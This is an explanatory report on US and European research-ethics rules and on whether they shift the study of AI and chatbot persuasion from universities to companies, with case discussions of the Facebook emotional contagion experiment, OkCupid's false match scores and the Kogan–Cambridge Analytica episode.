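# Do research ethics rules push the study of AI persuasion into companies?

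## Who needs ethics approval to experiment on people

In research ethics review, a committee examines a study on people before it begins. This committee, known as an ethics board, weighs the risks and decides what the researchers must tell participants. In the United States it is officially called an institutional review board, or IRB, and nearly every research university runs one or relies on another organization's.

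A company with a website or an AI chatbot can show different versions to different users and watch what they do, and no general federal law requires it to ask an ethics board first. Some researchers argue that this gap leaves companies with most of the knowledge about how AI persuades people (changes their beliefs or actions through communication), because they can study it easily while university scientists find it hard. Whether that is right depends partly on what the rules require and whom they cover.

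### Whom the Common Rule binds

The American rules grew out of medical scandals. The best known was a study in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and watched the disease run its course. Congress set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out ethical principles. In 1991, federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies last revised in 2017 and 2018.

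According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the Common Rule covers human-subjects research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines "institution" as any public or private entity, so it treats companies and universities alike. A company that takes a federal grant to experiment on people therefore comes under the rule. A professor who runs the same experiment with a private foundation's money does not, at least under this regulation.

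Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research?* describes a government proposal to extend the rules to every study at an institution that receives federal funding, including studies paid for by drug companies. The revised rule omits this provision and, if anything, narrows coverage. Each institution doing federally supported research gives the government a written assurance that it will comply. Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, noted in a summary of the changes that these assurances now apply only to federally conducted or supported work.

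A professor with private funding usually needs ethics approval because their employer requires it. Most American universities require staff and students to submit all human-subjects research for review, whoever funds it, and hold it to the Common Rule's standards or similar ones. Researchers who want to publish also face a check from journals, which doesn't affect companies that never submit papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many biomedical journals follow, expects authors to state whether an ethics committee assessed their work, and many psychology and general science journals have similar policies.

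### What counts as research, and who counts as a subject

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge," so whether a project counts as research depends on its purpose. A team that compares two sign-up pages to pick one is making a product decision, but the same comparison is research if the team runs it to learn how people respond to urgency. Many projects have both aims, and the regulation has no formula for separating them.

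The rule lists activities that it deems not to be research, among them journalism, public health surveillance and certain criminal justice and national security work. Product testing is not on the list, and the only exemption that mentions consumers covers taste tests and other food studies, so company experiments have no blanket exclusion. They fall outside the rule because the federal government has no part in them or because they aren't designed to produce general knowledge, and either reason is enough.

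A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction, or handles private information that identifies the person. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes, which easily covers changing how a chatbot talks to someone. The rule still doesn't cover research on private information that nobody can readily trace to a person, even as advances in AI and data analysis have renewed doubts about how well it protects people (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

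### The steps of review

If a study meets both definitions, the researcher next finds out how much review it needs. The lightest category is exemption, which removes most of the regulation's own requirements but not always all oversight. *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories*, a University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences notice to its researchers, says that exempt studies there are still subject to some board oversight.

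Many surveys and interviews are exempt. The 2018 revision added an exempt category that matters more for persuasion, "benign behavioral interventions." The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, and the researchers may collect data only through spoken or written responses, data entry or audiovisual recording. Either the records must not readily identify anyone, or disclosure must pose no reasonable risk to people's legal position, finances, job prospects or reputation. If neither condition is met, a board member checks the privacy safeguards in a "limited review."

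The regulation's examples of benign behavioral interventions are playing an online game, solving puzzles amid noise and dividing a small sum of cash with someone else. SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on these rules, explained the reasoning behind the category in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), saying that a board's review is likely to add little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance. Guidance for researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2019) considers a study in which adults play computer games for 75 minutes while the team measures blood pressure, pulse and the stress hormone cortisol. The games would probably qualify for the exemption, but the measurements rule it out.

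Researchers may mislead people about the nature or purpose of an exempt study only if those people are told in advance that they will be unaware or misled, and agree to take part. Some universities are stricter. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) excludes deception about anything that might upset people, and under it the missing information should be unlikely to change their willingness to take part.

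A survey experiment on persuasion, meaning a randomized study of recruited and consenting people in a setting the researchers control, can often qualify for this exemption. For example, a study in which adults agree to argue with a chatbot about tax policy for ten minutes, and state their opinion before and after, would probably qualify if the topic is not distressing. A covert field experiment, run where people ordinarily talk and without telling them, cannot use the exemption because the participants have not agreed to take part.

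A study that is not exempt may qualify for expedited review if it falls into a category that HHS has published and involves no more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no more likely and no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The chair or another experienced member, acting alone, can approve an expedited study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

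A full board has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. To approve a study, a majority of members must be present and a majority of those present must vote in favor. Members with a conflict of interest do not take part in the decision. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has rejected.

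The board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the arrangements for consent and privacy are adequate. Under the federal standard, boards weighing risk should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." A board reviewing a study of persuasive chatbots should therefore consider the risks to the people in the study, but not the chance that a propagandist might later use the findings.

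### Consent, waivers and debriefing

Studies that are not exempt require informed consent by default. Researchers must explain the study's purpose, how long it will last, what will happen and what risks they can foresee. They must also tell people that taking part is voluntary and that they can stop at any time without penalty.

A board can waive consent, or approve a version that leaves out elements such as the true purpose. To do so under the general provision it must find and document that:

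- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without the identifiers;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

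Ethics rules therefore don't forbid all covert experiments at American universities, but researchers have to persuade a board on every point, and much depends on judgment. They can reasonably argue that asking for consent first would spoil the study, because people may well behave differently if they know a chatbot is trying to change their minds. They would still have to persuade the board that the risk is minimal.

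The final condition is the regulatory basis for debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did and why. The words "whenever appropriate" make it weaker than many people assume, because a board can decide that debriefing would serve no purpose or would cause distress. The exemption for benign interventions does not mention debriefing, though a university's own policy can require it.

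These rules may loosen. In June 2026 eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online copy of the regulation, still had the same sections as the 2018 revision. But HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the Common Rule among the regulations it is "considering revising," with wider exemptions for some low-risk research and easier handling of trivial changes to a study. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a critical newsletter article from September, reported that HHS was still writing the proposal and also meant to redefine "undue influence," the term for improper pressure on people to take part. Wider exemptions would narrow the gap between universities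 and companies by reducing the requirements on universities. How much they would help persuasion research depends on wording that HHS had not published by September, especially on whether people would still have to agree beforehand.

### European universities

Europe has no single counterpart to the Common Rule for behavioral research. National laws and EU rules on clinical trials require official committees to review medical studies, but experiments in psychology or political science often fall outside those laws. Whether and how these experiments are reviewed then depends on university policy and funders' grant conditions, and practice varies between countries and even between faculties. Some committees can only advise. The University of Zurich faculty committee that assessed a covert persuasion experiment on the forum site Reddit could make recommendations, but the researchers were not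 legally bound to follow them. By contrast, when an American board refuses a study under the Common Rule, its decision is final within the institution.

### One experiment, three ways of running it

An A/B test randomly assigns a product's users to one of two versions, usually without telling them, and compares the results. Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether a warmer tone brings people back. It randomly assigns 200,000 users, half to the existing neutral tone and half to a warm one, and counts how many return within a week. If 41% of the neutral group and 43% of the warm group return, the company can attribute the difference to the tone, because random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike.

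A company with many users can detect small effects. With 100,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on that two-point difference is about 0.4 points, so the effect is clear. With 500 in each group, the margin is about six points, and the same result would be compatible with the warm tone driving people away. Return visits measure habit rather than belief, but the company could just as easily count donations or changed answers to a political question.

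Suppose a university lab builds its own chatbot, tests for a week whether a warmer tone brings users back more often, and plans to publish the results. This is research on human subjects, so the lab needs review by its ethics board, under the Common Rule if the study has federal money and under university policy if not. Even if the participants are volunteers who have agreed to take part, it is doubtful that the exemption for benign interventions applies, because a week of use may not be "brief" and an automatic log of return visits may not count as a spoken or written response. Expedited review is more likely, since the published categories include research on individual behavior. If the lab wants to keep the test secret from users, it needs a waiver of informed consent. A board might well grant one for a mild change of tone on a homework helper. It would have more reason to refuse if the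 chatbot were a companion for lonely people, because a warmer tone might deepen their dependence and the risk might no longer be minimal.

**The company runs it for product purposes.** The Common Rule does not apply because the federal government is not involved. It still would not apply if the company announced that it was seeking general knowledge about human attachment to machines and published the results, so the explanation people often give, that A/B tests are not research, is incomplete. The company may choose to have an internal review, and other laws still limit what it can do to its users. Maryland, unusually, has a state law that extends the federal standards to privately funded human-subjects research.

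When a professor and a company run an experiment together, the university's board must review the work if the professor helps run the test on users or receives records that identify them, because the university is then taking part in human-subjects research. If the study has federal support, the company can also come under the federal rule, because each institution engaged in a covered, nonexempt study must give the government an assurance of compliance. The American partners in such a study must generally rely on a single review board.

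Now suppose the company runs the test for its own reasons and later gives the professor data that cannot identify anyone. The professor has not intervened in anyone's life or obtained identifiable information, so the university may conclude that no review is necessary. Cornell University took roughly this view of its researchers' part in a Facebook experiment published in 2014. The distinction is supported by federal guidance from 2008, under which an institution is "engaged" in research when its employees or agents intervene or interact with subjects, obtain their consent or receive identifiable private information about them. Writing the paper does not by itself count. The case is harder if the professor suggests the two tones and the outcome measure before the test begins, then sees only anonymous results. Although the users' experience would be the same either way, a strict board could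 treat the company's engineers as carrying out the professor's experiment, while a more permissive one could treat the professor as a consultant.

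## The argument that ethics rules move influence research into companies

It is one thing to say that universities and companies work under different rules, and another to say that the difference decides who ends up with the knowledge. According to the displacement claim, strict ethics review at universities moves research on influence, or what people learn from it, into companies. The claim depends on four premises:

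1. Universities face stricter rules than companies.
2. Those rules stop or delay some studies of influence.
3. Companies run those studies instead.
4. Companies publish less of what they find than universities would have.

The first premise holds for most American universities and companies. In *Beyond IRBs*, Garfinkel notes the same contrast in research with very large datasets.

It is less certain whether the rules stop many studies, because boards can waive consent. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, reported receiving such waivers for online studies. That year, Facebook published an experiment in which it changed how much emotional content users saw. Yarkoni thought many boards would have waived consent for that experiment too, but would almost certainly have asked for some debriefing.

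*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about what had held back their work with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, difficulty with ethics compliance averaged 1.0, well below lack of time (2.6), funding (2.3) and access to participants (1.8). Technical researchers rated it 1.6, while researchers in fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction, who do more studies with human participants, rated it 0.67. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from being unfamiliar with the process.

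These averages count against the idea that ethics review is the main obstacle to human research on AI in general. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because the survey covered everything from interviews to field experiments, and boards could refuse a small class of studies outright without changing the average much. Researchers who never proposed a covert experiment because they expected a refusal could also have reported no difficulty.

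The third premise is that when a board stops a university study, a company runs it instead. That might happen, but the company might have run its own version anyway. Levine, in *what the Facebook mood experiment says about current research ethics*, suggests that if the academics had stayed out of the Facebook study, the company might well have gone ahead with no review at all. It is also possible that nobody runs the study. A company has an obvious reason to test whether a warmer chatbot keeps subscribers, but much less reason to find out whether people it persuaded about immigration still hold their new opinion six months later.

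Only the first of these outcomes is strictly displacement. A looser version of the claim still holds for the other two, because rules that hold back university research while companies continue theirs will still widen the gap between what companies and universities know.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. But a low publication rate need not mean a large loss to science. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, in a chapter for Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene's *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018), cites figures of more than 10,000 experiments a year at Google by 2016 and about 200 running at once on Microsoft's Bing. Meyer says that the vast majority of company research aims to develop or improve products;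 many of the results would not interest anyone outside the company.

### Four things that could move

People who say ethics rules move influence research into companies may mean that researchers, studies, data or publication move there, and evidence about one of these doesn't settle whether the others do.

In *Ethical review should apply to non-academic research, too* (2019), Iphofen, a research consultant, argues that unequal standards strengthen the incentives for skilled researchers to leave universities, which have ethics review, for better-paid jobs in commercial organizations. Because this argument combines ethics rules with pay, a count of departing scientists could not show which made them leave. Hiring academics can also lead companies to publish results. According to Meyer's chapter, companies such as Facebook and Microsoft compete for data scientists with academic backgrounds,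 many of whom want to publish some of their work.

Studies and data can move into companies while the researchers stay at universities. If a professor designs a chatbot test, a company runs it and the two publish together, the company holds the data, but the professor hasn't changed jobs and anyone can read the finding.

Companies may even gain influence over the scientific record by publishing, a possibility the fourth premise leaves out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that journals routinely waive the requirement for ethics approval when companies submit research, and they cite experiments on emotions, voting and the content people see. On their account, companies can then publish work that independent scientists "ethically cannot," and outsiders cannot repeat it. The phrase "ethically cannot" is too strong, because ethics boards do grant waivers.

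### The A/B illusion

In the best-known defense of company experiments, *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) observes that companies, lawmakers and doctors constantly impose new, untested practices on people, and that this seldom causes much alarm. Yet people become suspicious when a company runs an A/B test to learn which of two versions is better. Meyer calls this reaction the "A/B illusion" and regards it as a mistake. Psychologists have since run experiments to see how common it is.

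*New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer's commentary on an article she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, gives an example about retirement savings. A chief executive suspects that employees would save more if a letter told them how much colleagues of a similar age save. She could send the letter to everyone, but if savings then rose, she wouldn't know whether the letter was the cause. She could find out by sending it to a random half of them, provided she didn't explain the plan beforehand. Meyer argues that if it would be acceptable to send the letter to everyone or to no one, it should also be acceptable to choose at random who gets it.

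Economists do help companies run experiments like this one. Some managers refuse to debrief employees afterwards for fear of outraging them, while some university ethics boards require it. When neither side yields, the experiment doesn't happen and the manager relies on intuition. This is direct testimony that ethics requirements stop some studies of influence, but in these cases the research doesn't move into the company, and neither the company nor the university learns what the experiment would have shown.

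James Grimmelmann, a law professor, worried that readers would take the example as a reason for companies to avoid ethics boards. Meyer replied that it was not, and that she favors both prior review and debriefing when researchers experiment on people without their consent. Ryan Calo, another law professor, objected that not all experiments are acceptable just because some are, since firms sometimes experiment to extract money from their customers. Meyer had already limited the argument to low-risk tests where asking for consent would ruin the result and the people tested belong to the group that stands to benefit.

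Those limits matter a great deal for persuasion. The coin-toss argument works only if each option would be acceptable on its own. If a chatbot company tests two ways of using guilt to stop users from canceling, and neither would be acceptable as a policy, randomizing between them doesn't make the test acceptable. In a handbook chapter, Meyer accepts that the interests of companies and users can differ even when they seem to match. People may enjoy something now, such as a second helping of cake, and still wish they wanted less of it, so heavy use of a product is an imperfect sign that it serves them.

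The argument also applies better to product tests than to science. Meyer sets aside experiments on scientific questions unrelated to a company's relationship with its users, and much academic research on political persuasion is of that kind. A regulator who adopted the argument would give companies more freedom to experiment but give most university researchers on persuasion very little, which would widen the gap between them.

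### IRB laundering and regulatory arbitrage

In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) worries that academics will use companies to get around the rules. He calls it "IRB laundering" when a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one to escape ethics review and informed consent. He considers preventing this the most urgent task in this area, because otherwise the existing system of protection could unravel.

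A professor might try to avoid the ethics board by suggesting a chatbot test to a company and later receiving only anonymous results. In a passage in Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users*, Grimmelmann argues that researchers at federally funded universities cannot lawfully escape their obligations this way. Yarkoni, following Meyer's analysis of the regulations, thought the academics in the Facebook case had almost certainly stayed within the rules. In his view, they did nothing wrong if the company planned the experiment for its own purposes and the decision to publish came later, but they acted unethically if they came up with the idea and deliberately avoided review.

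Proving laundering would therefore require evidence of the order of events and the researchers' intentions, which a published paper rarely provides. Laundering also fits awkwardly with the fourth premise, because the academic does it in order to publish. The experiment moves into the company, but the result is still made public.

Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, extends the argument to trials of self-driving cars, predictive policing and "smart city" technology. Mollen borrows the term "regulatory arbitrage," which means organizing an activity to benefit from the more lenient of two sets of rules. The paper examines four possible grounds for holding university and company research to different standards: the research's risk, setting and purpose, and the researchers' professional duties. Mollen rejects the first three because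 universities and companies both do risky and harmless work, in similar settings, for a mixture of commercial and social purposes. Mollen acknowledges reaching no firm conclusion on professional duties, and relies there on arbitrage as a separate reason to bring the standards together.

That reason depends on researchers having an opportunity to avoid ethics review. Mollen uses the Facebook study to show how arbitrage could work, but expressly declines to suggest that the Cornell researchers meant to avoid review. Schroeder (2016), in *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, predicts more confidently that people will exploit the loopholes for as long as ethical standards cover only some research on human subjects. The prediction is plausible, but Schroeder draws it from the same case, and one disputed case cannot show how often people exploit them.

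In *Untangling research and practice*, the technology researcher danah boyd argues that people were angry at Facebook because they were increasingly uncomfortable with "big data" and with the company's ordinary practices. She thinks the debate about review boards and consent missed this. The essay calls for an ethics that covers corporate practice and research together. If boyd is right, research moving into companies is a secondary problem, because a company that stopped experimenting would still decide what its users see.

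Meyer is also skeptical of the line between research and practice, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. She thinks the distinction leads people to scrutinize experiments too much and untested policies too little. boyd's essay doesn't defend the experiments in this way, and boyd thinks holding them to university standards would leave most of the problems in place.

### Other reasons companies might know more

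All of these arguments depend on the difference in rules, but companies could still hold most of the knowledge about influence even if the rules were the same.

One reason is that companies control the users and data. Even without the Common Rule or university ethics boards, a professor would need the company's permission to change how a commercial chatbot answers its users or to read their conversations. Companies have also restricted research that involves no experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how social media platforms cut back the software connections academics had used to collect posts, and how X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Collecting public posts often needs little or no ethics review, so ethics rules cannot explain that loss of access.

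Money is another reason to do this research in companies. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed lost a major grant and could not run a study of people interacting with AI that would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Companies can offer higher salaries and have far more computing power for training and modifying large models. They also have more people to study. Meyer notes that some effects are so small that, outside governments, only companies such as Facebook have enough users to detect them.

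Fear of bad publicity could explain why companies keep results to themselves. Social Science Space's *on the ethics of facebook and drawing the right conclusions* (2014) argues that the Facebook study was novel because the company chose to publish it in an academic journal. Yarkoni made a similar point, adding that Facebook would probably publish less after the uproar. Meyer and five other ethicists, supported by 28 more signatories, raised the same worry in a *Nature* comment, *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014).

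This explanation is partly tied to ethics rules. Critics judged Facebook partly by the standards of university research, so those standards may have made publishing riskier even for a company they didn't bind. But the remedy would be different, because looser rules for universities wouldn't make a company less afraid of its critics.

Companies may also withhold results that make their products look harmful and publish favorable ones, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues believe technology companies already do. A company that fears a scandal will hide experiments that look manipulative, whatever they found, while one that wants to protect its product will hide unwelcome findings, even if they come from a survey that every participant agreed to take.

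Bo and colleagues found evidence against this argument. Some of their interviewees said that companies and non-profits struggle to study people, particularly when the research is risky, because they have no formal ethics review. A policy manager at one non-profit funds academic fellowships for this reason, which moves the work toward universities. Only seven of the 93 survey respondents worked in industry, so the finding may not hold at large AI companies, which can build their own review systems.

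### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics rules | Covert field experiments are rare at universities even when they are cheap and need no company's help. They become more common where rules loosen. | Boards approve most such proposals, or looser rules make no difference. |
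| Control of users and data | Universities lag even on studies that need no ethics review. Their output rises and falls with companies' access policies. | Academics get full access and boards still stop the work. |
| Pay and computing power | Researchers leave at similar rates in fields that don't study people. Well-funded universities catch up. | Researchers who study people leave faster than colleagues with the same pay on offer. |
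| Number of users | Universities lag mainly on very small effects. | Universities also lag on effects that a few thousand volunteers would reveal. |
| Fear of bad publicity | After a scandal, companies publish less and go on experimenting. | Publication holds steady, or experiments stop as well. |
| Hiding unwelcome results | Internal findings are worse for the company than published ones. | Internal and published findings agree. |

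The most informative cases are those where academics face only one obstacle. A university team can have a chatbot post arguments on a public forum cheaply and without the owner's cooperation, so if such studies are rare, the likeliest reason is ethics rules or the norms behind them. Experiments with paid, consenting volunteers usually get light review and don't need a platform's agreement, so a shortage of them would suggest that money is the obstacle. When a company gives academics access to its users, their ethics board is still in place, and its decisions show how much the rules matter once access is no longer the problem.

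Trends over time are harder to interpret, because a scandal can change several things at once. After news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, platforms cut academics' access, and companies had a new reason to fear publicity. Either change could explain a later fall in published research, even if ethics rules for universities stayed the same.

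## Case reports from social media: Facebook, OkCupid and Cambridge Analytica

Much of the argument about displacement goes back to one week in January 2012, when Facebook changed what hundreds of thousands of people saw on its site to learn whether their friends' moods would affect their own. The results appeared in a scientific journal in June 2014 and caused an uproar. A month later, the dating site OkCupid answered Facebook's critics by describing its own experiments. The third case, Cambridge Analytica, became a scandal in 2018. The documents suggest a different order of events from the story people often tell, in which an academic sold his research data.

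### The emotional contagion study

Emotional contagion means catching a mood from someone else. Psychologists had seen it in the laboratory, and Facebook's experiment tested whether written posts alone could cause it. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Adam Kramer worked on Facebook's data science team. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student when the experiment ran.

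From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who read the site in English. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted from the feed on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages, and Facebook did not alter private messages.

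Removing posts also leaves fewer posts in the feed, which might itself change behavior, regardless of their content. Each experiment therefore had a control group that lost a similar share of all posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so someone who lost a tenth of the positive posts should be compared with someone who lost 4.68% of all posts. Negative words appeared in only 22.4% of posts, so that experiment needed a separate control group.

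The study measured the share of positive and negative words in users' own posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted during the week, writing 122 million words in all. When users saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and negative words rose by 0.04. The Pew Research Center described this as about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 and four more negative words in every 10,000. When users saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06.

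The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual formula, a study needs nearly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, more than almost any university lab could recruit on its own. The researchers counted words and did not ask people how they felt, so the result is better evidence about what people write than about their moods.

The test had a larger effect on how much people wrote. They wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook held back positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it held back negative ones. Facebook depends on its users' posts and so has an interest in how much they write, which makes it easier to believe that the company had business reasons for the test.

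### Why Cornell did not review it

Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment because it concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research. According to the university, Hancock and Guillory took part in "initial discussions," analyzed results and helped to write the paper, but did not collect the data or have access to it.

*Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on Grimmelmann's blog The Laboratorium, compares this account with the others, and they are hard to reconcile. The Facebook paper credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with analyzing the data. If the Cornell researchers helped to design the experiment before it ran, "initial discussions" understates what they did.

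Cornell may still have read the rules correctly, because designing a study doesn't involve contact with subjects or access to identifiable information. In *Cornell University*, a VentureBeat news report from the time, Meyer agreed that federal policy did not require the board to review the study.

Columbia University psychiatrists Robert Klitzman and Paul Appelbaum objected in The Hastings Center's *Facebook's Emotion Experiment*. They cited federal guidance that at least one institution in a study must count as engaged, so that some board reviews it. The only other institution in this study was Facebook, which was not required to have a board. Because the study was privately funded, the guidance did not strictly bind anyone, and each party could follow its own rules without any independent committee weighing the risks.

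### The journal's expression of concern

PNAS's own rules might have closed the gap in oversight, because the journal required approval from the author's ethics board and a statement that participants had given informed consent. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, told reporters that the authors had said Cornell's board approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset." Fiske, who had chaired an ethics board for a decade, decided that the journal should not second-guess Cornell's.

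In a later notice, the journal described the authors' explanation differently. It wrote that they had stated the project fell outside Cornell's human research program because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. The difference is important because a board that declares a study out of scope hasn't judged its risks, as it would have if it had approved the study.

Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief, published that notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in July 2014. Verma (2014) wrote that asking for consent and letting people opt out are best practice in most instances under the Common Rule, which PNAS follows as policy. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to comply with the rule when it collected the data, and the rule did not stop the Cornell authors from using them. The editors therefore stood by their decision to publish, but Verma expressed concern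 that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with those principles. The accompanying correction concerned only Guillory's university affiliation. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research, found the notice hard to interpret because the journal seemed to be faulting a paper it still considered fit to publish.

### Criticism and defense

The paper had claimed that users consented because every user accepts Facebook's data policy. Klitzman and Appelbaum replied that Facebook added research to that policy four months after the experiment, and that few people read such policies. The subjects also appear to have included minors, although Facebook asks users their age and could have left them out.

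Kramer defended the experiment as a response to a real worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel bad or left out, though the results suggested the opposite. He also described the intervention as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content," which understates the change for users whose emotional posts had up to a 90% chance of disappearing on each viewing. Yarkoni argued that the study added no risk beyond that of using Facebook, and that companies run thousands of similar experiments every day.

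Commentators disagree about whether a university board would have allowed the experiment. Klitzman and Appelbaum doubted that it posed only minimal risk, the condition for waiving consent, because it set out to change people's moods, which can affect drinking, concentration and suicidal feelings. They conceded that it may not have altered anyone's mood enough to have such effects. Yarkoni thought the experiment was no different from users' ordinary experience, so it easily met the condition. Klitzman and Appelbaum found that kind of argument dubious, arguing that fitting a feed to someone's interests is less intrusive than trying to alter their mood.

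The lack of debriefing would have been easier to fix. *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical*, a Good Authority article by two emotion researchers, points out that Facebook could have emailed the participants afterwards to explain what it had done and why. Instead, their feeds went back to normal without an explanation.

The case supports the displacement claim's first premise, that universities face stricter rules than companies. It offers little support for the second, because no board refused or delayed the study, and Facebook did not take over an experiment that Cornell had stopped. If Facebook was going to run the experiment anyway, the academics' involvement brought a company finding into the scientific record, the opposite of what the claim predicts. If Hancock or Guillory proposed it and used Facebook to avoid review, that would be IRB laundering, but the public accounts don't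 establish that they did. One collaboration also can't show how many other academics avoid their boards or drop an idea because they expect a refusal.

### OkCupid's false match scores

On July 28, 2014, OkCupid's president, Christian Rudder, responded to the anger at Facebook with a blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014). He told readers that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time, and described three from his own site.

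The first was a promotion for a blind-date app rather than a true experiment. OkCupid removed all photographs for seven hours on January 15, 2013, and compared the results with an ordinary Tuesday. When the photographs came back, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had begun without them, and according to Rudder those conversations "melted away." In the second, the site hid the text of some profiles half the time it showed them. Rudder compared the ratings with and without text and concluded that the words accounted for less than 10% of what people thought of one another.

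The third test was the closest to persuasion. OkCupid calculates a match percentage for each pair of users, and the company wondered whether the score worked only because people believed it. It told pairs with a true score of 30% that they matched at 90%. These pairs sent more first messages and were also more likely to exchange four messages, OkCupid's threshold for a real conversation. The company then told some good matches that they were bad ones. Pairs who were a good match and knew it did best, but Rudder thought that "the mere myth of compatibility" worked as well as the truth when a pair had only one of them.

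Four messages is weak evidence that two people like each other, because someone who trusts the site's formula may keep a dull conversation going if a high score leads them to expect better. But the experiment shows that a number from a system that seems expert can change how people treat a stranger, a kind of influence that has little to do with argument.

In an interview for WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, Rudder admitted that the post was "sensationally written" and described the test as part of a continuum, since the company has to test any change to the matching formula against the old version. That defense covers tests of rival formulas, whose scores the company might believe, but not a score it knew to be false. OkCupid told the users their correct match percentage after the test, so in this respect it did more than Facebook, though Rudder's post doesn't say whether it also explained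 the experiment to them.

Leslie Meltzer Henry, a law professor at the University of Maryland, criticized Facebook and OkCupid for treating their terms of use as consent. In an October 2014 lecture, reported in Drexel University's *Speaker Calls for Regulatory Safeguards to Protect Social Media Users* (2014), Henry argued that the companies' experiments were research on human subjects and that people with no stake in the research should review it first. Critics also invoked Maryland's research law against both companies.

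No university took part in OkCupid's tests, so there was no academic project for ethics rules to displace. The case supports part of the third premise, since a company was running deceptive experiments on influence for its own purposes. It is ambiguous on the fourth. The public learned of some results, but from a blog post whose author chose "a few of the more interesting" experiments, and nobody outside the company could check them or see the dull and embarrassing ones he left out. An academic could also study the same question without a dating site's permission, by showing volunteers invented compatibility scores and explaining the deception afterwards, though this would lose some realism.

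### Kogan, SCL and the Cambridge panel

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist, joined the University of Cambridge in 2012. By 2018 he had been accused of passing research data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. *Cambridge researcher revealed he had access to 'very sensitive, private' Facebook messages*, a report in the student newspaper Varsity, said Facebook had banned him for "releasing data gathered for academic purposes." Kogan gave a different account to a British parliamentary committee in April 2018. He had every reason to present himself well, but his account is detailed and the university's statements agree with it on the main points.

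In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan says he began working with Facebook researchers in early 2013, using country-level totals that did not identify anyone. He then built an app that let people taking his lab's surveys share their Facebook information. Between 5,000 and 15,000 participants logged in. The terms promised that the data were for academic use, and a university ethics committee had approved the research.

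In February 2014 a doctoral student introduced Kogan to Christopher Wylie, who represented SCL, the parent company of Cambridge Analytica. Wylie first asked for help with surveys. When they later discussed Facebook, Wylie became interested in a large dataset on users' personalities that another Cambridge researcher, David Stillwell, had collected. Stillwell considered the offer for a few months and declined, because he had told his users that the data were for academic purposes. Stillwell and his collaborator Michal Kosinski then asked for $500,000 to build personality predictions instead. SCL thought the price unreasonable, and Kogan took on the work.

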